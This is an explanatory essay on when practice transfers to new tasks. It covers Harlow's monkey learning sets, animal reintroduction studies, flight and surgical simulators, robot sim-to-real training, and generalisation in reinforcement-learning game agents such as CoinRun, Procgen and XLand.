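In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported an experiment in which rhesus monkeys worked through 344 problems, each a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. The same object hid the food throughout a problem, whether it was on the left or the right, and the next problem used two new objects. A monkey could only guess on the first trial of a problem, so Harlow looked at the second. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that the monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems and on over 90% in the last 112.

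The monkeys' choices fit a rule known as "win-stay, lose-shift", in which they chose the first object again if it had food and switched to the other if it did not. They had not found a feature that marked the right object, because a feature that went with food in one problem might not in the next. Harlow called the acquired ability a learning set and described the process as learning how to learn. The monkeys now needed only one trial to solve a new problem, but their accuracy on first trials stayed at chance throughout, so a test of zero-shot transfer would have found no improvement.

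Long practice on too few problems did not make monkeys better at learning new ones. In one experiment that Medin reviews, monkeys had 2,000 trials on six problems and then did about as well on new ones as monkeys with no training. In another, monkeys that practiced on ten new problems each day went on to learn unfamiliar ones better than monkeys that practiced on three new problems and seven familiar ones.

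Learning also depended on how choices were rewarded, not only on the number of different objects. Five monkeys practised with only four objects, in every possible pairing, so that each object was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They then solved problems with new objects very well from the start, presumably because a fixed preference for any object had never worked for long. Squirrel monkeys were slower to form learning sets after 3,000 trials in which half of their choices earned food whatever they picked, even when they had seen 500 different objects. This resembles the result with dogs that could not control their shocks. Variety seems to help when the problems share a solution that the animal can discover.

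### Rule or cue?

An animal that has learned a cue responds to a particular thing, such as a red cube, while one that has learned an abstract rule can respond to a relationship between things it has never seen. Win-stay, lose-shift is an abstract rule, but monkeys could behave as if they followed it without having learned it.

Medin doubted that the monkeys had learned this rule. The same rule also solves reversal problems, in which the food moves to the other object partway through. Chimpanzees that had practised reversals with a few objects did well with new objects at once, but in monkeys, practice on one kind of problem usually helped only partly with the other. When experimenters taught "win-stay" separately, monkeys found it harder to learn to stay with an object that had just produced food than to abandon it. Medin proposed that monkeys learn to expect food from the objects, and not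 from the left or right side. This expectation narrows their attention to the two objects, so they need only one trial to choose between them.

Thomas (2012), in *Learning set formation and conceptualization*, requires success on the first trial with new examples, a stricter test for a concept. He and a colleague gave rats three scented balls, two with the same scent and one with a different scent, and rewarded them for choosing the odd one out. A rat that understood the principle could choose correctly straight away. Four rats performed at chance on first trials but got 76% of second trials right. They had learned to identify the correct scent quickly, but not that the correct scent was always the odd one out. Monkeys and apes learn the odd-one-out concept easily.

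This difference between species may be real, but an earlier comparison was misleading because rats have poor eyesight. Chimpanzees reached 90% to 100% on second trials after about 200 problems, while rats reached about 55% after 1,000, and some researchers used such figures to rank species by their ability to learn. When experimenters replaced the objects with scents, rats did about as well as chimpanzees. *Learning to learn* (Thomas, 2019) recounts that the psychologist who proposed the ranking in 1965 abandoned it nine years later. An animal that has the skill to solve a problem can still fail in a new setting because it cannot perceive the problem properly.

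### Crows and physical problems

Researchers can also separate rules from cues by changing the apparatus. In the trap-tube task, an animal has to get food out of a horizontal tube without letting it fall into a trap. Many species find this hard, and *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that parrots have mostly failed, perhaps because habits such as favouring one side hide what they understand. According to *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, animals behave very differently when they can pull the food instead of pushing it, so one failure is weak evidence that an animal doesn't understand how the trap works.

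Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) describe a cleaner test in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*. They gave crows a tube of water with food floating out of reach, which the crows could raise by dropping in stones. The crows did not think of this themselves, but they soon learned to do it and to choose objects that worked. Some discarded useless objects before seeing their effect on the water level. But the crows did not learn which objects to choose when the link between object and food was arbitrary.

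*Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* describes another experiment, in which crows learned to prefer large stones to small ones and tubes of water to tubes of sand. The experimenters then used large objects and water-filled tubes merely as signs of where food was hidden, and the crows failed this test. A bird that had learned only that large objects go with food should have passed, so the crows seem to have learned something about how the objects worked.

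In the water task, the food rises a little after each good choice, and this feedback could teach a bird without any grasp of causes. Feedback may explain part of Eurasian jays' success in the task, but not all of it, because they did less well when the food also moved closer after every stone but there was no visible causal connection. New Caledonian crows also make and use tools in the wild, which gives them an advantage with physical problems that few other species share.

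### From captivity to the wild

Reintroduction programmes test much more than one skill. *The effects of captive experience on reintroduction survival in carnivores* (Jule, Leaver and Lea, 2008) reviewed 20 releases of 983 captive-bred carnivores and 29 releases of 1,169 wild-caught ones moved to a new area. Over monitoring periods of 6 to 18 months, 32% of the captive-bred animals survived, compared with 53% of the wild-caught ones.

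Nearly half of the experienced animals also died. Moving to a strange place is dangerous in itself, so the gap of 21 percentage points is a better measure of captivity's effect on survival than the 68% of captive-bred animals that died. The gap is still approximate, because the two sets of releases involved different projects, places and mixtures of species. People caused over half of the deaths, mostly by shooting animals or hitting them with cars, according to Mongabay's *Two thirds of carnivores die when reintroduced into the wild* (2008). An animal that depends on people for food has little reason to learn to fear them. Jule named this lack of fear and poor hunting skills as major disadvantages of life in captivity.

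*The endangered brain*, a 2023 review, cites a more encouraging success rate of around 88% for projects using either captive or wild animals. This is compatible with the findings of Jule and colleagues, who counted surviving individuals rather than successful projects. A project can succeed even if most of the animals it releases die, as long as enough of them breed. Definitions of success also vary widely.

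### Ferrets in cages and pens

The black-footed ferret, a North American predator that lives among prairie dogs and eats them, almost died out in the 1980s. Conservationists caught the last 18 and bred them in captivity. In the early 1990s they compared two ways of raising the young, which Biggins (2000) describes in his dissertation, *Predation on Black-Footed Ferrets (Mustela nigripes) and Siberian Polecats (M. eversmannii)*. Some grew up in indoor cages 1.2 metres square and ate ground meat and mink food, plus a live hamster once a week. Others grew up with their mothers in outdoor pens of up to 280 square metres, where prairie dogs had burrowed into more than a metre of soil and the ferrets could hunt them.

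The survival rates come from *The effect of rearing methods on survival of reintroduced black-footed ferrets* (Biggins, Godbey and colleagues, 1998), which covers 282 young ferrets in Wyoming, Montana and South Dakota.

| Upbringing | Alive after about 1 month | Alive after about 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor cage | 11% | 2% |
| Outdoor pen from an early age | 30% | 20% |

The one-month comparison involved 138 cage-raised and 53 pen-raised ferrets. Only about a dozen were alive at nine months, so the tenfold difference at that point is imprecise. The survival rates are also minimums, because searchers with spotlights counted only the ferrets they found. Cage-raised ferrets spent more time above ground, where they were easier to spot, so the true difference may be larger.

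Pens differed from cages in many ways at once, including space, burrows, live prey and less contact with people. Some evidence suggests that a lack of killing practice was not the cage-raised ferrets' main disadvantage. In the Wyoming release of 1992, which supplied part of the same data, 32 of the 72 cage-raised ferrets had practised killing prairie dogs. Yet Biggins, Vargas and colleagues (1999), in *Influence of prerelease experience on reintroduced black-footed ferrets*, reported finding pen-raised ferrets at four times the rate of the cage-raised group. The cage-raised ferrets travelled further each night and settled further away, so they did not lack energy. But long journeys above ground expose ferrets to coyotes, and those raised in cages had never used a burrow as a refuge.

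The timing of the experience may also matter. In Montana, ferrets that lived in pens from the start survived best, those that moved into pens with their mothers at 60 to 90 days old came next, and those that moved later without their mothers did worst. The two groups that moved had only 24 and 13 animals, and no difference between any two groups was statistically reliable. The late arrivals had also spent about half as long in the pens.

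Before releasing any ferrets, the researchers released Siberian polecats, a close relative. Within six weeks, predators killed 81% of the 52 polecats raised in captivity, but only one of the five that had grown up wild in China, even though those five had never met a coyote. The wild-raised polecats also survived at a higher rate than captive-raised ferrets released in their native habitat. Five animals are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that experience of one dangerous environment may help in a distant one.

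How much this experience helps depends on the challenges of the new environment. Captive and wild bilbies, which are small marsupials, died at similar rates at an Australian reserve that kept out their mammalian predators. *Tailoring Release Protocols to Individual Species and Sites* reports that captive-bred stick-nest rats at the same reserve died more often than wild-bred ones. The captive-bred rats chose poorer shelters, and birds of prey killed many of them.

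### Lessons about predators

Some programmes teach animals about a single danger rather than rebuilding a whole habitat. Shier and Owings (2006), in *Effects of predator training on behavior and post-release survival*, randomly assigned 18 young captive-born prairie dogs to training or a control group. Over two weeks, the trained animals repeatedly met a live ferret, a live rattlesnake or a stuffed hawk while hearing recorded alarm calls, and the control group met a harmless rabbit. A year after release, the trained group had survived better, but with so few animals the difference could be due to chance.

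Larger experiments with fish have had mixed results. In *Survival benefits of antipredator training in captive-reared salmon*, Klemme, Hyvärinen and Karvonen (2025) exposed young salmon to pike and to the chemicals that injured salmon release, then put them and untrained controls into artificial outdoor streams with live pike. In one experiment, pike ate 161 of about 470 salmon in a week, and the trained fish had a 38% lower risk of death (p = 0.023). The analysis covered only six streams, each holding either trained or untrained fish, so differences between the streams could explain some of the gap in survival.

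In their other experiment, with 144 older salmon, training brought no benefit. Even after two years in captivity, untrained fish reduced their time in the part of the stream with a caged pike by 77%, while trained fish reduced theirs by only 23%. Klemme and colleagues suggest that the trained fish may have grown used to the smell of pike because nothing attacked them during training. The successful training used a live pike inside the salmon's tank, while the unsuccessful training only piped in the smell. This difference in realism may explain the different results, but the fish also differed in age. Of four earlier studies that measured the survival of trained fish in natural or nearly natural conditions, two found a benefit and two did not.

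Captive-bred hamsters provide further evidence that the training setting matters. According to *Improving the success of reinforcement programs*, two weeks in a field enclosure improved their reactions to a model predator, and most of the improvement lasted at least a month. Repeated exposure to the model alone did not improve their reactions.

### Second chances and inheritance

Harlow's monkeys lost only a piece of food when they guessed wrong, and they used the mistake to get the next trial right, but a ferret that misjudges a coyote dies before it can learn from the mistake. An animal that learns very well may therefore do no better in the wild than one that cannot learn, unless something keeps it alive long enough. *Mortality of Siberian polecats and black-footed ferrets released onto prairie dog colonies* reports that polecats given extra food after release survived longer. More ferrets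 also survived in Montana in the year when managers fenced out coyotes and shot more of them, although the habitat was better that year too. Neither finding shows that the survivors used the extra time to learn.

These animals inherited much of what they did right. Griffin and colleagues (2000) conclude that training can strengthen an animal's existing responses to predators, but that it may be difficult to teach proper avoidance to an animal that lacks the necessary movements. They expect training to work better for individuals that have grown up without predators than for species that evolved without them.

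Captivity can also change what animals inherit. Biggins found that polecats became bolder over four generations in captivity, both when exploring a new place and when facing a model predator. *Increasing generations in captivity is associated with increased vulnerability of Tasmanian devils* found that devils whose ancestors had spent more generations in captivity were more likely to be hit by a car after release. Differences between captive-born and wild-caught animals therefore reflect ancestry as well as upbringing. The ferret comparison largely avoids this problem, because the cage-raised and pen-raised animals came from the same captive stock.

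The animals also inherited their goals. A ferret doesn't have to be trained to want food and safety from predators, and it wants the same things in a cage as on the prairie.

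## When does practice in a simulator carry over to the real task?

The outdoor pens that helped young ferrets survive were a kind of simulator. They imitated the prairie, but mistakes in them did little harm. Pilots and surgeons practise in simulators for the same reason, and engineers now train many robots in them. Simulators provide the clearest successes in research on transfer. Because they can be built with more or less detail, researchers can also use them to study which features of the real task the practice has to share.

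### Hours saved in the air

A flying school needs to know whether simulator time is worth its cost. The transfer effectiveness ratio, which the aviation psychologist Stanley Roscoe proposed in 1971, helps to answer that:

Transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − X) / S

As in the formula for percentage transfer, C and X are the two groups' hours in the aircraft. S is the simulator group's hours in the simulator. A ratio of 1 means that each simulator hour replaces one hour of flying. The table shows an invented course that takes 50 flying hours without a simulator. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

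| Simulator hours | Flying hours still needed | Percentage transfer | Ratio | Flying hours saved per extra simulator hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 45 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 42 | 16% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 39 | 22% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 37 | 26% | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Percentage transfer keeps rising while the ratio falls, because the first hours cover most of what the simulator can teach. If a simulator hour costs a quarter as much as a flying hour, an extra simulator hour saves money only if it replaces more than 0.25 flying hours, so of these options the school should choose 20 hours. The ratio of 0.33 at 40 hours is misleading because it is an average over all 40. Training with 40 simulator hours is cheaper than training with none, but the second 20 cost more than they save.

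Real students show the same diminishing returns. In 1973 Povenmire and Roscoe compared student pilots who had spent 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer, and each block of hours saved less flying than the one before. In 1977 Orlansky and String collected from flight simulator studies 34 ratios of flying time saved to simulator time. The median was 0.48, so an hour in the simulator typically saved about half an hour in the air, but the ratios ran from −0.4 to 1.9. A ratio above 1 is possible because students can restart a landing at once in a simulator but have to fly round again in a real aircraft.

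Robert Hays and colleagues published a meta-analysis of flight simulation in 1992. They found 247 articles and reports, but only 26 experiments were described in enough detail to analyse. In over 90% of the comparisons, jet pilots who trained in both a simulator and an aircraft did better than those who trained only in an aircraft. Simulators that tilted and shook to imitate the aircraft's motion trained jet pilots no better than simulators that stayed still.

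### Keyhole surgery

In keyhole surgery, surgeons work through small cuts with long instruments while watching a screen. The instruments pivot at the cut, so when the surgeon's hand moves left, the tip moves right. Without a simulator, trainees would have to get used to this on patients.

Neal Seymour and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 16 surgical trainees to standard training with or without practice on a virtual-reality simulator. On the simulator, which showed no organs, trainees held a floating sphere with one instrument and burned targets off it with the other until their scores matched those of experienced surgeons. Each trainee then cut a real patient's gallbladder away from the liver, supervised by a surgeon who did not know which training the trainee had received. Reviewers, who also did not know, counted errors on video. The simulator group averaged 1.19 errors per operation,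 compared with 7.38 for the other group. *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence* notes that the simulator group's performance also varied less. The review describes a 2004 trial of 20 trainees in which simulator practice led to faster operations on real patients, with fewer errors and more economical movement.

Eight people per group is very few, but larger trials also found benefits. *Transferability of Simulation-Based Training in Laparoscopic Surgeries*, a systematic review of randomised trials, concludes that simulator training improves performance in the operating theatre more than conventional training does. In one of its trials, 50 surgeons learned to repair hernias. Those who practised on a physical model until they had mastered the procedure operated faster, and their patients had fewer complications.

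Other trials found less benefit. *Immersive Extended Reality (I-XR) in Medical and Nursing for Skill Competency* summarises one in which medical students removed a gallbladder from a dead pig. Students who had practised in virtual reality and on a simple box trainer finished about 24% faster and made 22% fewer movements than students with no training, but examiners rated the two groups' skill about the same (40.2 against 37.1 on one scale, p = 0.55). In *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance* (Ohtake, Makiyama and colleagues, 2021), 12 trainees removed a pig's kidney. The title somewhat overstates the result, because simulator training made no significant difference to operating time or to four of the five kinds of skill rating.

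Seymour's trainees and the hernia surgeons had to keep practicing until they reached an expert standard. This may partly explain why their results were better than those of a fixed course, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### A space game for pilots

Space Fortress is a computer game that psychologists designed in the 1980s to study learning. The player steers a ship on a screen with no cockpit, horizon or runway. The ship keeps drifting unless the player turns it and thrusts the other way. The player also fires at a fortress, dodges its shells, and tells friendly mines from hostile ones by remembering letters.

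Daniel Gopher, Maya Weil and Tzvi Bareket (1994) gave cadets at the Israeli Air Force flight school ten hours of the game, with training in how to divide their attention among its parts. These cadets flew better in later test flights than a comparison group who had not played. In an interview with SharpBrains, *Cognitive Training for Basketball Game-Intelligence* (2006), Gopher said that the improvement was 30% and that the flight school later adopted the game.

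He argued that a simple game can even be better than a realistic simulator, because a game that looks nothing like an aircraft doesn't give trainees the illusion of flying one. No simulator on the ground can reproduce the feel of flying upside down, and trainees may come to rely on sensations that the real aircraft doesn't produce, which would be negative transfer.

The comparison cadets had no substitute activity, so the study has the same weakness as the early brain-training experiments. A later study of the same game was less encouraging. In 2012 Hyunkyu Lee and colleagues trained volunteers on Space Fortress and tested them on a range of other tasks. The volunteers improved greatly at the game, but the paper's main result is its title, "Performance gains from directed training do not transfer to untrained tasks".

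Both results could be right, because flying an aircraft has much more in common with Space Fortress than most laboratory tests do. Both tasks involve steering something with momentum while watching several other things. If that explains the results, what the cadets gained is closer to the transfer Thorndike would have predicted from identical elements than to a general improvement in attention, even though the two tasks look very different.

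Games that resemble the aircraft can help too. *An Empirical Evaluation of Transfer-of-Training of Two Flight Simulation Games* tested 37 gamers on three tasks in a professional F-16 simulator. Some played Falcon 4.0, a realistic F-16 game, some played a civilian flying game, and the rest played neither. The Falcon players did substantially better, although neither game was made for teaching. However, the Falcon players had chosen the game themselves and may have known more about the aircraft before they started playing. The study also didn't test whether their skills carried over to a real aircraft.

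### The reality gap

The case for practising in simulation is stronger for robots than for people, because reinforcement learning can take millions of attempts, and real robots are slow and break. A computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, each faster than real time.

Every simulator gets some of the physics wrong. Real motors respond late, joints flex, and friction changes as surfaces wear. Training adjusts the network to do whatever scores well in the simulator, which can include movements that work only because of a mistake in the simulated physics. Engineers call the resulting drop in performance on a real robot the reality gap.

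One remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers have the simulator pick a new friction value at random for each practice run, rather than trying to find the correct one. They also vary mass, motor delay, lighting, colour and anything else they are unsure of. A grip that works only at one level of friction will fail in most runs, so training discards it. If the ranges are wide enough, real conditions fall within the variation the network has practised on. Training takes longer, and the resulting movement is often more cautious, because the network has to handle many conditions that don't occur in reality. The method also doesn't prepare the network for a feature of reality that the simulator leaves out altogether.

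OpenAI used an extended version in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The simulator began with a single setting and automatically widened each range whenever the network did well. The network trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten attempts on the real hand, it solved cubes needing 15 turns 60% of the time and those needing 26, the most possible, 20% of the time. The cube had electronic sensors that reported the angles of its faces. Variation made a large difference. A network trained with ranges set by hand completed about two steps on average before failing, while the best network trained with automatically widened ranges completed about 27, though it had also trained for much longer.

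The hand also coped with conditions absent from training, such as wearing a rubber glove or being prodded with a toy giraffe. This may be because the network kept a memory of the current attempt. When the researchers erased that memory partway through a simulated attempt, the hand slowed down and then recovered, which suggests that the network was learning how that particular cube behaved during each attempt. Harlow's monkeys had similarly learned how to learn by working through hundreds of varied problems.

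Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, was trained by a different method. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) flew the real drone, recorded how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's, and added those errors to the simulator before training Swift further. Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. But a change in lighting could have caused errors in its camera system, and it could not keep flying after a crash, whereas the human pilots sometimes did.

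### Robots in 2026

OpenAI's hand and Swift each did one task. Developers now try to train a single model to do many tasks and control several robot bodies. They usually use a "vision-language-action" model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Google DeepMind announced its latest such model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

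Google tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks, from serving food with tongs to using a laboratory pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier models, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. On two working Mercedes-Benz production lines, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and sorted them into containers in the order the cars needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model kept track of the job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

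This success rate is far better than the 20% on a hard Rubik's Cube, and it was achieved in a real factory, though picking up brackets is also easier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the line's speed. Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, adds that a human worker makes almost no mistakes at this job, and that a 4% failure rate matters on a car assembly line.

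It is hard to say how much of the 96% is due to simulation, because neither Abel nor Gasgoo gives the simulated share of the training. Abel reports that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general reasoning model, generated thousands of simulated trials and "digital twins", which are simulated copies of particular workplaces. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* describes a mixture of simulation, video and people steering robots by remote control for Gemini Robotics 2, the version released in the summer, but it doesn't give proportions either. The factory result is therefore weaker evidence for sim-to-real transfer than Swift, which learned to race almost entirely in simulation, but the factory result is stronger evidence of what robots can do.

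Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) gives a better idea of the limits. It reports tests of a smaller model from the same family on two kinds of robot that the model had not previously controlled. With the least practice data for each task, the model succeeded 7% of the time on one robot and 24% on the other. These rates rose to 53% and 76% with the most data, while its predecessor reached only 7% and 33% with the same data. Earlier training had mostly made the model quicker to learn, so testing only its first attempts would have missed most of the benefit. The document also lists a limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in training.

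Argon can now prepare for a new task by building the simulator itself. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and had to throw drink cans into a pedal bin. Argon made a simulated copy of the bin, practised balancing on three legs while pressing the pedal with the fourth, and then did the same with the real bin. Rao gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the method can work.

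### What the practice has to share

Psychologists distinguish how closely a simulator looks and feels like the real task from how closely it matches what the learner has to attend to and decide. The second seems to matter more for learning.

Geoffrey Norman, Kelly Dore and Lawrence Grierson reviewed 24 studies in 2012 that compared realistic and simple simulators for medical skills, including listening to hearts, basic surgery and resuscitation. Both kinds were usually better than no training, but the realistic ones were only 1% or 2% better than the simple ones on average. *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training* describes a study in which students who practised in virtual reality improved about as much at keyhole surgery tasks as students who used a plain box with real instruments. Single studies like this are often too small to detect a modest difference,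 but combined with the review and the results from the simulators that did not move and the surgical simulator with no organs, it suggests that realism alone adds little.

Skills can carry over even when the simulator doesn't look real. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues at OpenAI trained a robot vision network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, garish colours and textures. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Because the colours were random, it couldn't use them as clues and had to rely on shape and position, which were the same in both settings.

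Physical likeness matters when the skill is physical. Seymour's simulator had no gallbladder, but its instruments handled like a surgeon's, which the trainees needed to learn to use. In another study in the same review, people played a video game for half an hour on either a Nintendo Wii or a PlayStation 2. Their scores at moving beads with surgical instruments rose after both games, but their suturing did not improve. Everyone in the study played a game, so the bead scores may have risen only because people repeated the test. *Game-like digital training tools* (2012) reached a similar conclusion about a trainer for reading aircraft instruments. People became very good at the game, but how likely this was to carry over to practical use depended strongly on which mental and perceptual skills the game had developed.

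As a rough rule, a difference between the simulator and reality matters if it would change what a skilled person should look at or do next. Replacing a gallbladder with a sphere changes little about how to hold something steady while cutting beside it, but leaving out a motor's delay changes when a robot has to start closing its fingers. By this rule, an artificial office with crude graphics could prepare an AI agent well for a real office if its deadlines, messages and consequences were realistic, while a beautifully drawn fantasy world might not prepare it at all.

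### Who chose the task?

In nearly all these cases, someone picked the real task first, then designed the practice for it. The table shows how much people contributed, even in the most impressive robot results.

| System | What the model had to do | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand | Turn the cube without dropping it | The order of turns, from a conventional solving program |
| Swift | Steer and control its speed | The track, the order of the gates and a reward for progress towards the next one |
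| Apollo 2 | Grasp and place loose brackets | The parts, the containers and the sequence |
| Spot with Argon | Work out how to press the pedal and reach the bin | The instruction, and a list of checks to make on the way |

Engineers also build the simulator for a known real task. They choose what to vary and by how much, test the trained system on a real machine, and improve the simulator if the system fails. The published success rate usually comes at the end of this process. If an agent learned to trade or fight in an ordinary game, nobody would have adjusted its training to fit the real world, and the same is true of agents tested on video games they have never seen.

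These results are therefore good evidence that competence can transfer when people have specified the skill, but they provide very little evidence about the other three conditions. Swift could not want to race. The human trainees did have their own aims, but they had them before the training began. The cadets, for example, already wanted to be pilots before they played Space Fortress.

Argon's pedal-bin demonstration weakens one part of this argument. If models can reliably build their own practice settings, a skill could carry over to tasks that no engineer had in mind during training, and competence would depend much less on human preparation. But Rao still set the goal in that demonstration. In the prompt, Rao told the model which cans to pick up and which bin to put them in, and to make sure that the robot's front right foot was over the pedal before stepping down.

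## How far do game-playing agents trained from scratch generalise?

Engineers corrected the racing drone Swift's simulator to match one real task, but nobody does this for an agent that learns an ordinary game from scratch. Such an agent's abilities elsewhere depend on what it happened to learn from the game, which is often surprisingly little. A small change to the screen can ruin a skilled agent's play.

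### Why agents memorise

A network can often score well in training without learning what a person would see as the point of the game. Suppose a platform game always starts with the same pit. An agent could learn to jump whenever a pit is close, or to jump 40 steps after the start. Both habits earn the full score, so the reward doesn't favour the more useful one, but jumping at step 40 fails if the pit is moved. Researchers call this overfitting, because the network fits details of its training that won't recur elsewhere.

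For years most researchers tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, so the results didn't show whether the agents' skill carried over to new levels. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver et al., 2017) tested agents on variations of Breakout, an old video game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The variations shifted the paddle, put a wall in the middle of the screen, made half the bricks deduct points when hit, or required the player to juggle several balls. The ball still moved in the same way. An agent trained with A3C, one of the best reinforcement learning methods of the time, failed at these variations without retraining.

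Kansky and colleagues were promoting a rival system, the Schema Network, which learned rules of cause and effect between objects, planned with those rules, and handled the variations without further training. But they assumed a vision system had already picked out the objects, which removed much of the difficulty.

### How many levels are enough?

The usual measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap:

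Generalisation gap = average score on training levels − average score on unseen levels

If an agent completes 95% of its training levels and 70% of new ones, its generalisation gap is 25 percentage points. This gap measures zero-shot transfer, because the agent gets no practice on the new levels. A small gap doesn't by itself show that an agent generalises well, since an agent that fails every level also has no gap.

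Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured the gap in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using a simple platform game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of each level, must avoid obstacles that kill it on contact, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so an agent can be given any number of them. Researchers later used CoinRun to study which goals agents learn, but this experiment measured only skill.

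Nine agents trained for 256 million steps each. Eight had a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, while the ninth got a new level on every attempt and saw about two million in all. The agents with fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and even the one with 16,000 did noticeably worse on unseen levels than on its training levels. The ninth agent did best on unseen levels. Since all nine had trained for equally long, the difference came from the variety of levels. Variety had mattered in the same way for monkeys forming learning sets.

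Even with the number of training levels fixed at 500, other changes improved performance on new levels. A better network design helped, and so did covering random patches of the image with random colours, a technique related to the domain randomisation that roboticists use. Adding randomness to the agent's moves, for example by occasionally overriding its choice, helped most. This makes memorising moves less useful, because the agent can't count on being in the same place at, say, step 40 each time.

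CoinRun is a single game, so the same group at OpenAI built 16 games for the Procgen benchmark, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, then plays levels drawn from the full range. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that leading RL methods such as PPO, the method used for CoinRun, still left significant gaps in all 16 games.

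All of this is near transfer, because only the layout changes while the rules, controls and look of the game stay the same. Each Procgen agent is also trained on only one game, so the scores don't show whether mastering one game would make an agent better at the other 15.

### Breakout to Pong

One explanation for these failures is that networks don't learn relations. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2019), in *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer*, argue that a network learns to map particular pictures to particular moves and fills in the gaps between pictures it has seen, whereas people learn relations such as "keep the paddle level with the ball". If the height of the screen doubles, a player can still use that relation but can no longer rely on memorised positions.

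One study tested generalisation by training several systems on Breakout and then having them play Pong, where the paddle moves up and down instead of left and right. The study's own model, DORA, compares examples, extracts relations such as "above" and "right of", and looks for correspondences between situations.

| Player | Games of Breakout before the test | Pong with no further training |
|---|---|---|
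| DORA | 1,250, the first 250 with random moves | Good from the first game |
| Two people new to both games | 300 each | Good from the first game |
| Standard deep RL network | 31,003 | Poor |
| The same, with DORA's object detector | 20,739 | Poor |
| Graph network | 10,000 | Poor |
| Network trained on correct moves, with DORA's object detector | 4,002 | Poor |

DORA matched the Breakout rule "ball to the right, so move right" with the Pong rule "ball above, so move up". After practising Pong until they were competent, the four networks played Breakout badly, whereas DORA and the two people returned to it easily.

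Two people are too few to say much about people in general. The comparison with the networks is stronger, because two of the networks received the same objects as DORA and still failed. But Doumas and colleagues also built into DORA a way of comparing positions and a procedure for finding analogies, and DORA relies mostly on these when the game changes. The networks had to learn everything from one game, which the CoinRun results suggest is about the worst training for generalisation. A network trained only on Breakout earns no more reward by learning a relation than by learning a long list of positions.

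The experiment leaves open whether ordinary networks cannot learn abstract relations or can learn them only when the training is too varied to memorise. The obvious next experiment was to make the training far more varied than a few thousand levels of one game.

### Millions of games

In 2021, DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. The worlds contain ramps, platforms and simple coloured objects, and a player's goal might be to hold a purple cube or to keep a yellow sphere out of an opponent's sight. Each agent receives a description of its goal along with its view of the world. By the end of training, the final agents had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks over 200 billion steps.

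The agents then faced games that had never appeared in training, and earned at least some reward in every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. They could also take part in games researchers had designed by hand, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. In many tasks, when they did not know how to reach a goal, they often showed a simple form of persistence, moving objects around until something worked and then stopping.

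An agent can earn some reward while playing badly, and in many games the agents were far from good. DeepMind also tested whether the training made later learning easier. After about 30 minutes of extra training, the agents mastered some difficult new tasks that agents starting from scratch could not learn at all. Many copies of the game ran at once, so those 30 minutes contained 100 million steps, far more experience than a person gets in half an hour of play.

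AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team presented in 2023, came much closer to learning at human speed. The team added hidden rules to XLand that the agent had to discover. For example, two particular objects might vanish when they touched and leave a third. AdA could attempt each task several times and remembered earlier attempts, while its network's weights stayed fixed. It typically experimented on early attempts and used what it found on later ones. On 30 hand-designed tasks it had never seen, it adapted within a few minutes of play, about as fast as people did on the same tasks, although it failed some that people could do.

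This is what Harlow's monkeys did with pairs of objects, on a much larger scale. Variety still mattered at that scale, as agents trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion did better than agents with a pool of 200 million. AdA's success makes it hard to argue that ordinary networks can only store particular responses to particular pictures, because memorised moves don't help when the rules are new and hidden.

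AdA's test tasks all used the same physics, controls and kinds of object as its training tasks, and their hidden rules were new combinations of familiar parts. AdA could not have played Breakout, which has a flat screen and a paddle, let alone a game with written dialogue. By widening the training, DeepMind made many more tasks count as near transfer, but it did not show that an agent could handle tasks outside XLand.

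### Agents that arrive with knowledge

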